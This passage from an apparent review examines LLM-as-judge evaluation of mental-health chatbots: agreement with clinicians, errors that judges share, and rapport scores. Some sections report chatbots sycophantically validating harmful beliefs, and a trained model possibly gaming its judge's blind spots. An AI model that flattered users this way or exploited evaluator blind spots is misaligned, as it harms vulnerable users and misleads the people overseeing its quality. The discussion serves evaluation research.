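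The table gives the range across the four judges, without each judge's scores for its own model.

| Attribute | ICC, consistency | ICC, absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | 0.68–0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.31–0.73 | 0.14–0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
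| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73–0.90 | 0.39–0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36–0.87 | 0.18–0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

The empathy scores resemble the invented example of the lenient judge. GPT-4o ranked the chatbots much as the experts did (consistency 0.84), but its average score was 4.78 compared with the experts' 3.96, and absolute agreement was only 0.29. A team using GPT-4o to pick the most empathetic chatbot might have chosen well, but one that required an average score of 4.5 would probably have approved chatbots that the experts would have rejected.

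The high consistency figures do not show that the judges scored individual replies well. Badawi and colleagues first averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations, so each intraclass correlation compares nine averages. Averaging can make a very poor judge of single replies look excellent. Suppose that only 5% of the variance in single scores reflects lasting differences between chatbots, and that the rest is noise which the judge and the experts do not share. Their scores for single replies would correlate at 0.05. Averaging over 1,000 conversations divides the variance of the noise by 1,000, so the correlation between the averages would be

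$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95/1000}=0.98.$$

The individual errors in the study seem to have been large. Claude's average score for relevance was only 0.05 points above the experts', but its mean squared error was 1.00, or a typical error of about one point on a five-point scale. Some of that error presumably comes from the experts, whose scores for single replies are also inexact. Averaging is reasonable for ranking chatbots, but it doesn't justify using the judge to find the rare reply that needs a clinician's attention.

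Nine averages are also too few for precise estimates, even though they summarise tens of thousands of scores. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's consistency on empathy runs from 0.33 to 0.89. Badawi and colleagues therefore rate the judges as good on guidance and informativeness but are less certain about them on empathy.

They also conclude that judges can't yet score safety reliably, but the evidence for this is weaker than the low intraclass correlations suggest. The experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots ran only from 4.46 to 4.96. An intraclass correlation compares the differences between chatbots with the error, so it tends to be low when the chatbots hardly differ, even if the error is small. All four judges had a smaller mean squared error on safety than on any other attribute. But a judge that gave every reply a 5 would also have had a small error, because the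 replies were so safe. The study had too few unsafe replies to show whether the judges would catch them.

### A judge that always preferred the same model

In a blinded study with clinicians, an AI judge appeared to beat the human benchmark, but the study did not show that the judge could tell good replies from bad. Beikzadeh, Asadollah Salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, trained a small Mistral model to balance qualities such as empathy, trust and respect for the patient's autonomy with safety. GPT-5 was the judge and played 50 patients, based on profiles from a survey of people with mental health problems. Each simulated patient chose between the trained model's reply and the original model's, and the majority choice was the verdict.

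Six licensed clinicians did the same task as the judge on 100 questions, without knowing which model had written which reply, and could also declare a tie. Excluding questions on which the clinicians' votes were tied, the judge agreed with their majority on overall preference 70.3% of the time. A single clinician agreed with the majority of the others 65.5% of the time. On safety, the judge agreed with the majority 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the average clinician.

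The comparison is fairly well matched, but the 70.3% agreement is misleading. The judge preferred the trained model on every question without a tie, so the figure is just the share of those questions on which the clinicians also preferred it, 64 out of about 91. Always choosing the trained model would have produced the same result.

Cohen's kappa was therefore zero. Beikzadeh and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to one answer being much more common than the other, and it remained high. But no measure of agreement can show that the judge can identify the exceptions if it never names one. This was almost inevitable because the team chose the 100 questions to reflect the judge's verdicts on the full set of 600, where it had almost always preferred the trained model. GPT-5 had also supplied the preferences used to train the model, which may help explain why the judge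 chose it so often.

The difference between 70.3% and 65.5% is small. With about 91 questions, the 95% margin of error on the judge's figure alone is around nine percentage points. Agreement among the clinicians was also low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.05 for overall preference and 0.18 for safety.

The study does support a simpler conclusion: clinicians usually preferred the trained model, and the judge correctly identified that overall preference. This might be enough for a team comparing two models. Before trusting the judge's verdict on any particular question, the team would need a different test, with enough questions on which the original model gave the better reply.

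### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

All these checks use clinicians' ratings as the standard, although the clinicians often disagreed. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied this disagreement in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote prompts about conditions such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them.

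Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing their differences. They then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement ranged from 0.09 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.30 for active listening. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the reliability only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

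Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and by 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but not large. The figure for replies that might reinforce hallucinations was also 0.60, so disagreement seems to be greater in high-risk situations generally.

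The psychiatrists also differed in strictness. Expert A's scores averaged 4.19, Expert B's 3.76 and Expert C's 3.64. The gap was widest on boundaries, where Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. In an interview, Expert C explained that a high score required the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy.

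In interviews, the experts also showed broader differences. Expert A first looked for anything that might hurt someone. Expert B worried about replies so cold or generic that the person would close the chat and not try again. Expert C thought a reply could suit one cultural community and be completely wrong for another.

### Noise or different standards

These results may mean that the psychiatrists' ratings are too noisy to validate a judge. Their average rating for boundaries had a reliability of 0.22, so even a judge that perfectly measured whatever standard they shared would correlate with that average at only about √0.22, or 0.47. A team that found a correlation of 0.3 couldn't tell whether it was low mainly because of the judge's errors or because of noise in the psychiatrists' ratings.

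If the disagreement is random, averaging the scores of more raters will reduce its effect. The reliability of an average of $n$ raters is $nr/(1+(n-1)r)$, where $r$ is the reliability of one. With the study's overall figure of 0.27, a team would need 11 psychiatrists to reach 0.80, and for boundaries it would need 42. Writing clearer criteria may be much cheaper than hiring more psychiatrists, since practising clinicians reached an agreement of 0.77 when they used the structured suicide-risk rubric of *VERA-MH* (2026).

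Jafari and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the psychiatrists hold legitimate but incompatible views of good care. If so, adding raters would make the average more precise but not more meaningful. If Expert A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives it 2, the average of 3 is a judgement that neither expert made. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that over 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting also split almost evenly when the researchers polled them on safety, empathy and correctness. In that article, Jafari advises preserving the disagreement rather than averaging it away.

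The scores for boundaries fit this reading well, because someone who gives the same score 332 times is unlikely to be guessing. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Only one expert represented each approach, so the study can't separate the effect of an approach from one person's habits. People can also explain their ratings coherently afterwards without having followed that reasoning at the time. Jafari and colleagues describe Expert C as consistently strict, partly because this expert gave the highest scores for potential harm. But a 5 on the severity rubric means no foreseeable harm, so high scores on that factor would mean that Expert C was lenient.

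A team could distinguish between these two explanations by having each clinician rate some of the same replies again a few weeks later. If clinicians repeat their own scores but still differ from one another, they probably have different standards. If they disagree with their own earlier scores about as often as with their colleagues' scores, most of the disagreement is noise. The answer may well differ between factors.

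Some differences of principle are also easier to handle once the rubric separates facts from values. Experts A and C could probably agree on whether a reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help, but they would still disagree about how much each should count. A team could then check the judge on the two factual questions and publish the ranking under each expert's weights. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion can settle such disputes, because one expert would have to give up a clinical philosophy, but this approach doesn't require that.

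When a matter cannot be split this way, a team can report the judge's agreement with each clinician as well as with the average. In MindEval, the average tau was 0.38, but the judge's tau was 0.42 with one psychologist and 0.16 with another. The judge agreed with the first psychologist more closely than any of that psychologist's colleagues did. The judge's approach may have resembled that psychologist's, or the psychologist may have been the most consistent rater.

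### Who sits on the panel

Raters on a panel can agree well with one another without measuring the right thing. Three experts and the five crowdworkers rated the news summaries that Narayanan analysed, and both panels' averages were reliable. A judge based on Qwen 2.5 correlated with the experts at 0.55 and with the crowdworkers at 0.04, averaged over four qualities. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did.

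The experts' scores depended partly on which system had written a summary. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system, so their ratings were reliable but nearly useless for comparing systems. It is unclear why the two groups differed, partly because only the experts had seen one another's scores before giving their final ratings.

The choice of panel matters in emotional support too. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) looked for replies that endorsed a user's own account of events, for example by agreeing about who was to blame. Such replies can sound warm while reinforcing a damaging interpretation. Two judge models agreed substantially with clinically trained raters about which replies endorsed the user's account. By majority vote, a lay panel identified only 60% of the cases that both trained raters had identified,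 so a judge that matched the lay panel perfectly would miss the other 40%.

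## Errors that judges share with each other and with the graded model

Judge models, like lay raters, can miss the harm in a reply that sounds kind, and so can the chatbot that wrote it. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which constant exhaustion makes a user feel "like I'm just a useless person". The assistant answers gently that the user may be "limited" and would do better to avoid situations that keep confirming it. The assistant accepts a belief that a cognitive therapist would want to examine, but a judge that treats warmth as a sign of good care could still score the reply highly.

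A judge and the model it grades may make the same mistakes because their training is similar. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a paper on chatbots' replies to users who have delusions, cites evidence that training on human approval steers models towards what users believe rather than what is true. Training for warmth makes them validate false beliefs more often. Judge models are usually general-purpose chatbots with the same kind of training, so the tendency that produced a reply may also lead the judge to approve it.

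Shared error differs from self-preference, which appears as a gap between the rankings of a model's own judge and those of outside judges. If every judge ranks a gentle but harmful reply two places too high, there is no gap, and replacing one judge with another doesn't change the reply's rank.

Shared errors are easiest to see on test questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge marks another model's wrong answer as correct when the judge makes the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Counselling has no answer key, but a chatbot that rightly questions a client's belief could lose points in the same way if the judge would have accepted it.

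A more specific rubric can help judges tell warmth from agreement. *FIGS* (2026) uses separate prompts to score sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the proper acknowledgement of feelings such as fear or hurt. To score acknowledgement, the judge ignores the reply's warm words and checks whether the rest still addresses the person who shared those feelings. On new transcripts, the judge agreed with human labels at a weighted kappa of 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for acknowledgement, about as well as people had agreed with one another on an earlier set.

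### What a panel can average away

A common response to unreliable judges is to use several. Suppose each of $k$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors correlate at $\rho$. The sum of the errors has variance $k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If judges' errors were independent, averaging three judges' scores would reduce the error variance to a third of a single judge's. If the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is 0.6, averaging three scores leaves 73% of that variance, and adding more judges cannot reduce it below 60%.

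Adding judges does not reduce a bias they all share. If a chatbot writes warmly in every session and each judge scores it one point too high for that, the panel's average will be one point too high whether it has three judges or three hundred. Calculating $\rho$ from that chatbot's sessions alone would not reveal the bias, because a correlation does not depend on the average error.

A correlation of 0.6 between judges' errors is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The judges' errors correlated at 0.56 on 400 general pairs and at 0.60 on 300 pairs about safety. The effective number of independent judges is $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, where $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. It was about 1.4 on both sets. The majority vote was right on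 68% of the safety pairs, compared with 71% for the average single judge.

Choosing judges from different developers reduces self-preference, but it did not reduce shared errors. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between three Gemini models. The errors of small open models correlated at only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five small models to six leading models raised the accuracy of the majority vote on the safety pairs from 67% to 71%. On the general pairs, however, the three strongest judges did better without the small models.

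It isn't clear why the leading models make similar errors. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with preference rewards, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is some evidence that preference training alone doesn't cause the similarity, though the test did not concern warmth or mental health.

Shared errors also affect significance tests, because ten judges' votes on 100 pairs contain much less information than 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs from one part of their data. They found a significant difference in 79% of the sets when the test treated all votes as independent, and in 52% when it counted each pair once. A team comparing two chatbots should therefore treat the session, not the individual vote, as the unit of analysis.

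In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If judges with the same individual error rates had made their errors independently, their majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

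Judges with quite different designs can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary judge models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. When Jev, one of the decision models, was highly confident but wrong, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about half the time.

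All these studies count any difference from the human label as an error, but the label itself may be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or the raters' unwritten conventions could also make judges agree more with one another than with people. This matters in counselling because clinicians often disagree, so when three judges all differ from one psychiatrist, the psychiatrist's label may be the unusual one.

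Voting can still protect a team from choosing a poor judge. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, asked seven yes/no questions about each of 64 replies to simulated users with psychosis, including whether the reply validated a delusion. Kappa against two human raters' agreed verdicts was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.56 for Kimi and 0.74 for the majority vote of the three. The vote scored slightly below the best judge, but a team may not know in advance which judge is best.

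### When judges agree with each other but not with people

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, a Microsoft Research study, covers 42 judges, of which 15 are original models and 27 are modified versions. Its clearest results come from five of the original models, which scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people also rated each answer. The table gives average correlations between pairs of individual raters, because averaging the ratings first could favour the judges.

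| Rubric | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two rubrics, which the researchers class as subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did. If judges and people had responded to the same qualities with similar noise, a judge's scores should also have correlated with a person's at about 0.36. The actual correlations were lower, which suggests that the judges shared a standard that the people did not. The gap was much smaller for task quality, which depended on requirements a rater could check.

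The researchers also estimated how well a larger panel of judges would do, using the average of two people's ratings as the target. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation would rise from about 0.25 for one judge to 0.40 for an unlimited number, just below the third person's 0.43. An unlimited panel of people would reach about 0.73 if their ratings all correlated equally, so the judges' shared standard greatly lowers their panel's correlation with the target. On task quality, two judges were enough to beat the third person.

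The figures of 58% and 66% are a poor guide to counselling in English. They come from five judges, which may be weaker in some of these languages. The difference between judge–judge and judge–person agreement ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to almost zero in Telugu. None of the three rubrics measured whether a person felt understood, and only one was checkable. Rapport is more like the subjective rubrics than the checkable one, so a counselling benchmark could well have the same problem. To find out, a team would need at least two human raters per session, so that it could report judge–judge, judge–person and person–person agreement together.

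### Twenty models in almost the same order

Agreement between judges was far higher in *HealthBench-Psych*. GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 20 models' replies to 610 conversations, and Kendall's tau between their rankings was 0.926 to 0.947. Any two judges ordered only five to seven of the 190 model pairs differently.

This shows that the ranking hardly depends on which of the three judges a team uses. But agreement was fairly easy to reach because the models' average scores ranged widely, from 0.18 to 0.63, and averaging over 610 conversations removed most of the random error. The top five models were statistically tied, so the study provides little evidence about whether judges can distinguish good chatbots from slightly better ones.

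The criteria probably helped too. Physicians had already decided what a good reply should contain and written it as yes/no items, so the judges only had to check each item. This is a strength, and it fits the Microsoft result for task quality. But it also gives the judges a shared source of error, because all three will overlook a fault that no criterion covers.

Three clinicians checked which conversations belonged in *HealthBench-Psych*, but they did not check the judges' grades. All three judges scored the newest model in each of the Claude, GPT and Kimi lines below its predecessor. Their agreement does not show whether the newer models are worse at these conversations or the criteria reward something those models do less often, such as covering many points in one reply.

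The judges also differed in strictness. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.59 with the Claude judge and 0.70 with the Gemini judge, so a pass mark of 0.65 would have given opposite results.

### A fault that the majority never saw

A majority vote can discard a correct observation that only one judge made. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 19 models play emergency doctors while a simulated patient pressed for a scan, antibiotics or opioids that guidelines advised against. Three judges classified each of the 1,425 conversations by majority vote, according to whether the doctor gave in, refused appropriately, refused badly, or avoided the question.

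Two physicians independently classified 95 of the conversations. They agreed almost perfectly with the panel on whether the doctor had given in, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. But the physicians labeled five and ten conversations as avoidance, while the panel labeled none. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the label for seven, but GPT-4o mini and Grok-4 Fast, which never used it, outvoted Gemini each time. The panel also labeled 53 conversations as appropriate refusals, compared with the physicians' 47 and 42, so it probably counted some evasive responses as appropriate refusals.

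The numbers are small, and one physician saw twice as much avoidance as the other. The panel's excellent agreement on the main outcome is not evidence that it judged avoidance, which was rarer, equally well. In counselling, the rare label may be the important one, as when a chatbot answers a hint of suicidal thoughts with sympathetic generalities. A team could keep majority voting for the common categories and send a session to a clinician if even one judge gives it a rare label, though this would produce more false alarms.

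### Training a chatbot on a judge's scores

Shared errors become more serious when developers use the judge for training. *TherapyGym* does this, but it also checks its judge unusually thoroughly. Two cognitive behavioural therapy practitioners from the research team first rated 116 simulated sessions between them without knowing which model had played the therapist. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, caught 61 of the 71 safety failures they had marked and raised 68 false alarms. It missed five of the 26 failures to address a crisis. On 133 sessions led by human clinicians, it gave much higher skill scores to those that outside raters had labelled good than to those labelled poor.

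The team then used the judge's scores to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on nearly 18,000 sessions with simulated patients. The model held several sessions with each patient, and training made the replies in the higher-scoring sessions more likely. The reward was the sum of the scores for nine therapy skills, minus a penalty for each safety failure the judge flagged.

A judge's score is the session's true quality plus an error. Training on the judge's scores can raise them either by improving the counselling or by increasing the error in the model's favour. In an ordinary benchmark, a judge's blind spot affects only the replies that happen to fall into it, but training makes such replies more common because they earn undeserved reward. If the judge mistakes agreement for empathy, the model learns to agree with its clients, and testing it with the same judge would then count that agreement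 as an improvement.

In one of the team's experiments, including a safety penalty in the reward lowered the average rate of safety failures from 38% to 13% by the judge's count. Without the penalty, the rate rose to 43%, even though the skill scores still improved greatly. The judge detected these failures, but the reward did not include a penalty for them. A failure that the judge cannot detect would go unpenalized even with the safety penalty in place.

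Blinded ratings by the two practitioners suggest that most of the improvement in skill was real. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average score rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and the judge's rose from 0.16 to 0.59. They agreed less with the judge on safety after training. Both had found an average failure rate of 38% before training, but afterwards the practitioners found 20% and the judge 13%. Training would produce such a gap if it partly exploited the judge's blind spots, but with only 20 sessions per condition, the gap could also be due to chance.

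DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini also scored the sessions, and both preferred the trained model by a wide margin. The preference is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Claude, but all three judges could still share an error. Ratings from a clinician outside the project are better evidence on this point. The clinician, who didn't know which model was which, gave an average of 0.19 to ten sessions by the original model and 0.69 to ten by the trained one.

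The team also tested two simple ways of gaming the judge. In 320 sessions, they inserted therapy jargon into the therapist's replies or made the replies longer without improving them. Neither change raised the score. The researchers acknowledge that a model could still exploit something subtler. One candidate is warm validation of a harmful belief.

### Tests for shared errors

The surest way to find out what a judge misses is to give it sessions with known faults. The *TherapyGym* benchmark contained no medication advice, so the team added one sentence of it to each of 30 sessions. The judge flagged all 30 altered sessions and none of the originals. With only 30 sessions, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Some of the added sentences also named a drug and a dose, which made them easy to spot.

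Han and colleagues built a harder test by pairing each of 500 user messages with a harmful, a neutral and a helpful reply, matched for length and supportive tone. A judge model with a rubric scored 0.35 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives harmful and harmless replies equal weight. If a third of the test replies were harmful, calling every reply harmless would have scored 0.40. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.50, and their own method, which estimates how a reply changes the user's mood and distorted beliefs, scored 0.65. The comparison may be unfair to the judge, since the other two methods were probably trained on other examples from the same benchmark. It still suggests that a judge with a general rubric is poor at detecting harmful replies written in a supportive tone.

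To test for shared errors, a team should give every judge the same sessions with planted faults and count the faults they all miss. Suppose three judges each miss 20 faults out of 100. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only about one fault in common. If they all miss the same 12, the judges share a blind spot or those faults are very subtle. Clinicians who read the same sessions blind can help distinguish these explanations, because they should also miss many of the 12 if the faults are subtle. Making harmless edits to some sessions also helps, because a judge then can't score well by flagging anything that looks altered.

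Planted faults cover only the errors that somebody thought of. To find other shared errors, clinicians can review a random sample of the sessions that every judge passed. The clinicians should not see the judges' verdicts, and some sessions on which the judges disagreed should be mixed in so that the clinicians don't assume every session is fine. Many teams send clinicians only the disagreements, where shared errors are least likely to be.

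*HealthBench-Psych* used this kind of check when selecting its conversations. A language model had screened 5,000 conversations for mental-health content, and the researchers mixed 150 that it had rejected, unmarked, into the set that clinicians reviewed. The clinicians accepted nine (6%), which exceeded the 5% limit the researchers had set, so they revised the instructions and screened the rejected conversations again. In the next round, the clinicians accepted one of 25 unmarked rejects (4%), which was below the limit, although 25 conversations are too few for a precise estimate.

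The same method would work for safety verdicts, but the sample has to be large. If clinicians find no missed fault in 100 sessions that all the judges passed, the true rate could still be about 3%. In a benchmark with 5,000 such sessions, that would be 150 sessions with a missed fault.

Changing the voting rule rarely removes the shared errors a team has found. Kohli tried established methods of weighting the votes, and they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted human labels to choose a voting rule, but on eight outside datasets their procedure chose a plain majority every time. The human labels are probably more useful for rewriting the rubric to cover the faults the judges missed. The team would then need to plant new faults to test the revised rubric, because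 the old ones were used to write it.

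## What the scores show about rapport

Rapport scores are harder to check than safety scores. Researchers can plant a dangerous sentence in a transcript and see whether a judge misses it, but rapport is partly the client's experience, and a judge has only the text. A client may write politely to a counsellor they distrust, or curtly to one they rely on.

Researchers have compared judges' scores with trained observers' ratings, with clients' own ratings and, occasionally, with how the clients were doing. The scores have generally agreed most closely with the ratings of observers, who read the same transcripts as the judge and know little more about the client.

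### The forms of the Working Alliance Inventory

Besides the twelve-item short form, the Working Alliance Inventory has a full 36-statement therapist form, according to *Effectiveness of Telepsychotherapy Versus Face-to-Face Psychological Intervention for Perinatal Anxiety*. The observer form words its statements differently. In *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a short version with four statements about the bond: the client and counsellor like each other, they trust each other, the client feels confident in the counsellor's ability to help, and the client feels appreciated as a person.

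Because observers have to infer the answers, they also use a different scale. In the 2024 study, they rated the strength of the evidence for each statement from 1 to 5, rather than how often it was true, and a 3 meant that the transcript contained no evidence either way. A middling score can therefore mean a lukewarm relationship or a transcript with little evidence about it. A careful observer would probably give the woman's short exchange with the chatbot about her sister a 3 for trust.

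### Clients, therapists and outcomes

Igra and colleagues pooled 22 studies of clients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders, personality disorders or substance misuse. These clients rated the alliance 0.46 standard deviations higher than their therapists did. An earlier meta-analysis had found a gap of 0.63. The gap depended on the questionnaire. It was 0.37 with the Working Alliance Inventory, 0.81 with a group of other general scales, and 0.03 with a scale designed for community psychiatric care, which only two studies used.

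The correlation between clients' and therapists' ratings shows whether they agree about which relationships are strong, which the gap between their average ratings does not. *Acceptance, Safety, and Effect Sizes in Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, a small pilot study, found a correlation of 0.52. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* found a correlation of 0.14, which was not statistically significant. A judge that closely matches therapists' ratings could therefore still predict clients' ratings poorly.

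Psychotherapy researchers care about the alliance largely because it predicts outcomes. *Psychotherapy Works* cites a meta-analysis of 295 studies, covering more than 30,000 therapies, in which alliance and outcome correlated at 0.278. The alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Most of the studies measured the alliance once, during therapy, so part of the correlation may arise because clients who already feel better rate their therapists more highly.

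The link between alliance and outcome may be weaker when therapy takes place in writing. Knaevelsrud and Maercker (2006), in *Does the Quality of the Working Alliance Predict Treatment Outcome*, studied 48 people with post-traumatic stress who completed writing assignments online and received written feedback from a therapist. Participants rated the alliance highly, at 5.8 out of 7 on average, but the correlations between these ratings and improvement were only 0.13 to 0.33, possibly in part because the ratings were consistently high and so varied little.

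In the patients' ratings, the bond was also only weakly related to the rest of the alliance. Goal and task scores correlated at 0.90, whereas bond scores correlated at 0.31 with goals and 0.15 with tasks. A judge that scores only rapport may therefore reveal little about whether client and therapist agree on the goals and tasks of therapy.

### How closely judges match trained observers

Li and colleagues (2024) collected 859 text-based sessions between nine professional counsellors and 82 clients in China. Four people wrote guidelines describing what an observer should look for at each score on each item, and three of them rated 79 sessions. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.39 with the three raters' average when it had no guidelines. A general description of the scale made no difference, but the detailed guidelines raised the correlation to 0.50.

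Asking GPT-4 to cite evidence from the transcript before scoring barely helped overall, but it did help with the hard-to-judge item about whether client and counsellor like each other. The correlation for that item rose by 76% with the detailed guidelines, and by a further 32% when GPT-4 also had to cite evidence.

The improvement is good evidence that precise instructions help. But the raters wrote the guidelines themselves, so the improvement partly shows that a judge can follow their rules. Observers with a different idea of the alliance might agree with the judge less. The 79 sessions also came from only eight clients.

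The study also shows that a judge can be repeatable without being accurate. GLM-4, another of the judges, gave almost identical scores when it rated the same session again, with an intraclass correlation above 0.99, but its correlation with the raters never exceeded 0.47. GPT-4 was much less repeatable, at around 0.7, but slightly more accurate.

Chen and colleagues found closer agreement. Their judges scored transcripts of human therapy in English, and across 15 measures of rapport, empathy, disclosure and emotion, the scores correlated with those of trained raters at 0.66 on average. The correlation was 0.68 for rapport and ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 for the four empathy measures. The raters were university students with some background in psychology, and the researchers caution that these results do not show agreement with clinicians.

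The study also reports an intraclass correlation for rapport of 0.81 between judge and raters, compared with 0.72 among the raters. These two figures are a poor way to compare the judge with a person, because both describe the reliability of averaged ratings. If two sets of scores with equal spread correlate at $r$, their average has a reliability of

$$\frac{2r}{1+r},$$

which gives 0.81 for a correlation of 0.68. The 0.72 apparently describes the average of six students, in which case any two of them would agree at only about 0.30. By the formula given earlier for comparing one rater with an average, a seventh student would correlate with the other six at about 0.46. The judge's 0.68 is well above that, assuming that the researchers compared it with the six students' average. As an observer of rapport, it seems to be better than a typical student.

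A more capable model does not necessarily judge rapport better. With identical instructions, the intraclass correlations of six models ranged from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.87 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini, which is much older and smaller than Opus, reached 0.81.

The rapport scores agreed with observers but were not useful for predicting how much clients disclosed in the next session. Chen and colleagues tested this using 119,233 client turns from 37 clients. The standardised coefficient was −0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.017 to 0.012), so any association was tiny. Empathy in the therapist's previous turn had a small but clearly positive coefficient of 0.086.

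The researchers suggest that their rapport scores reflect what an observer sees rather than what the client feels. They cite earlier research in which clients' and observers' views of the alliance were only weakly related and the clients' ratings predicted outcomes better. The previous session's rapport may also be a poor predictor of disclosure, whoever rates it. Telling these explanations apart would require the clients' own ratings, which the transcripts did not include.

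### CARE and the clients' own ratings

*CARE* (2026) does have such ratings. Li and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2024 study, used 793 of the Chinese text sessions. The 82 clients had filled in the client form after each of these sessions, and the counsellors had filled in their own form after 728 of them. The table compares several raters' scores with the clients' scores. The error is the average squared difference from the client's rating on the five-point scale, so lower is better.

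| Rater | Correlation: goal | Correlation: task | Correlation: bond | Error: goal | Error: task | Error: bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clients' own counsellors | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.36 | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 2.03 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 2.36 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Guessing the clients' average every time | – | – | – | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.86 |

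The counsellors who held the sessions also rated them, but GPT-4o's scores correlated more strongly with the clients' scores, even though it had no special training for the task. This may be because GPT-4o was more consistent, not because it understood the clients better. It applied one standard throughout, while each counsellor has a personal idea of what deserves a 4, and pooling ratings made to different standards lowers their correlation with the clients'.

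The last row of the table, calculated from the spread of the clients' ratings, shows the error from guessing the same score after every session. Guessing 3.9 for goals each time would have come closer to the clients' ratings than GPT-4o did, and almost as close as CARE. GPT-4o's scores still help identify which sessions clients rated higher. Rescaling them to fit the clients' ratings would reduce the error for goals from 2.03 to about $(1-0.43^2)\times1.04=0.85$, but this requires client ratings, which a benchmark with simulated clients doesn't have.

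CARE is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trained on the clients' ratings. Before training, its correlations were 0.24 for goals, 0.36 for tasks and 0.26 for the bond. Training on the ratings alone raised them to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.44. The rest of the improvement came from training on 9,516 written explanations of the ratings. GPT-4o drafted each explanation after seeing the client's actual rating, and one of two licensed counselling experts corrected it. Because the clients had supplied only numbers, the explanations are informed guesses at their reasons.

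The researchers tested CARE on clients whose sessions they had left out of its training, but they also used those sessions to choose the best-performing stage of training, so the correlations are probably a little too high. The untrained judges are older models, and current ones may do better. Even CARE's correlation of 0.46 for the bond accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the clients' ratings.

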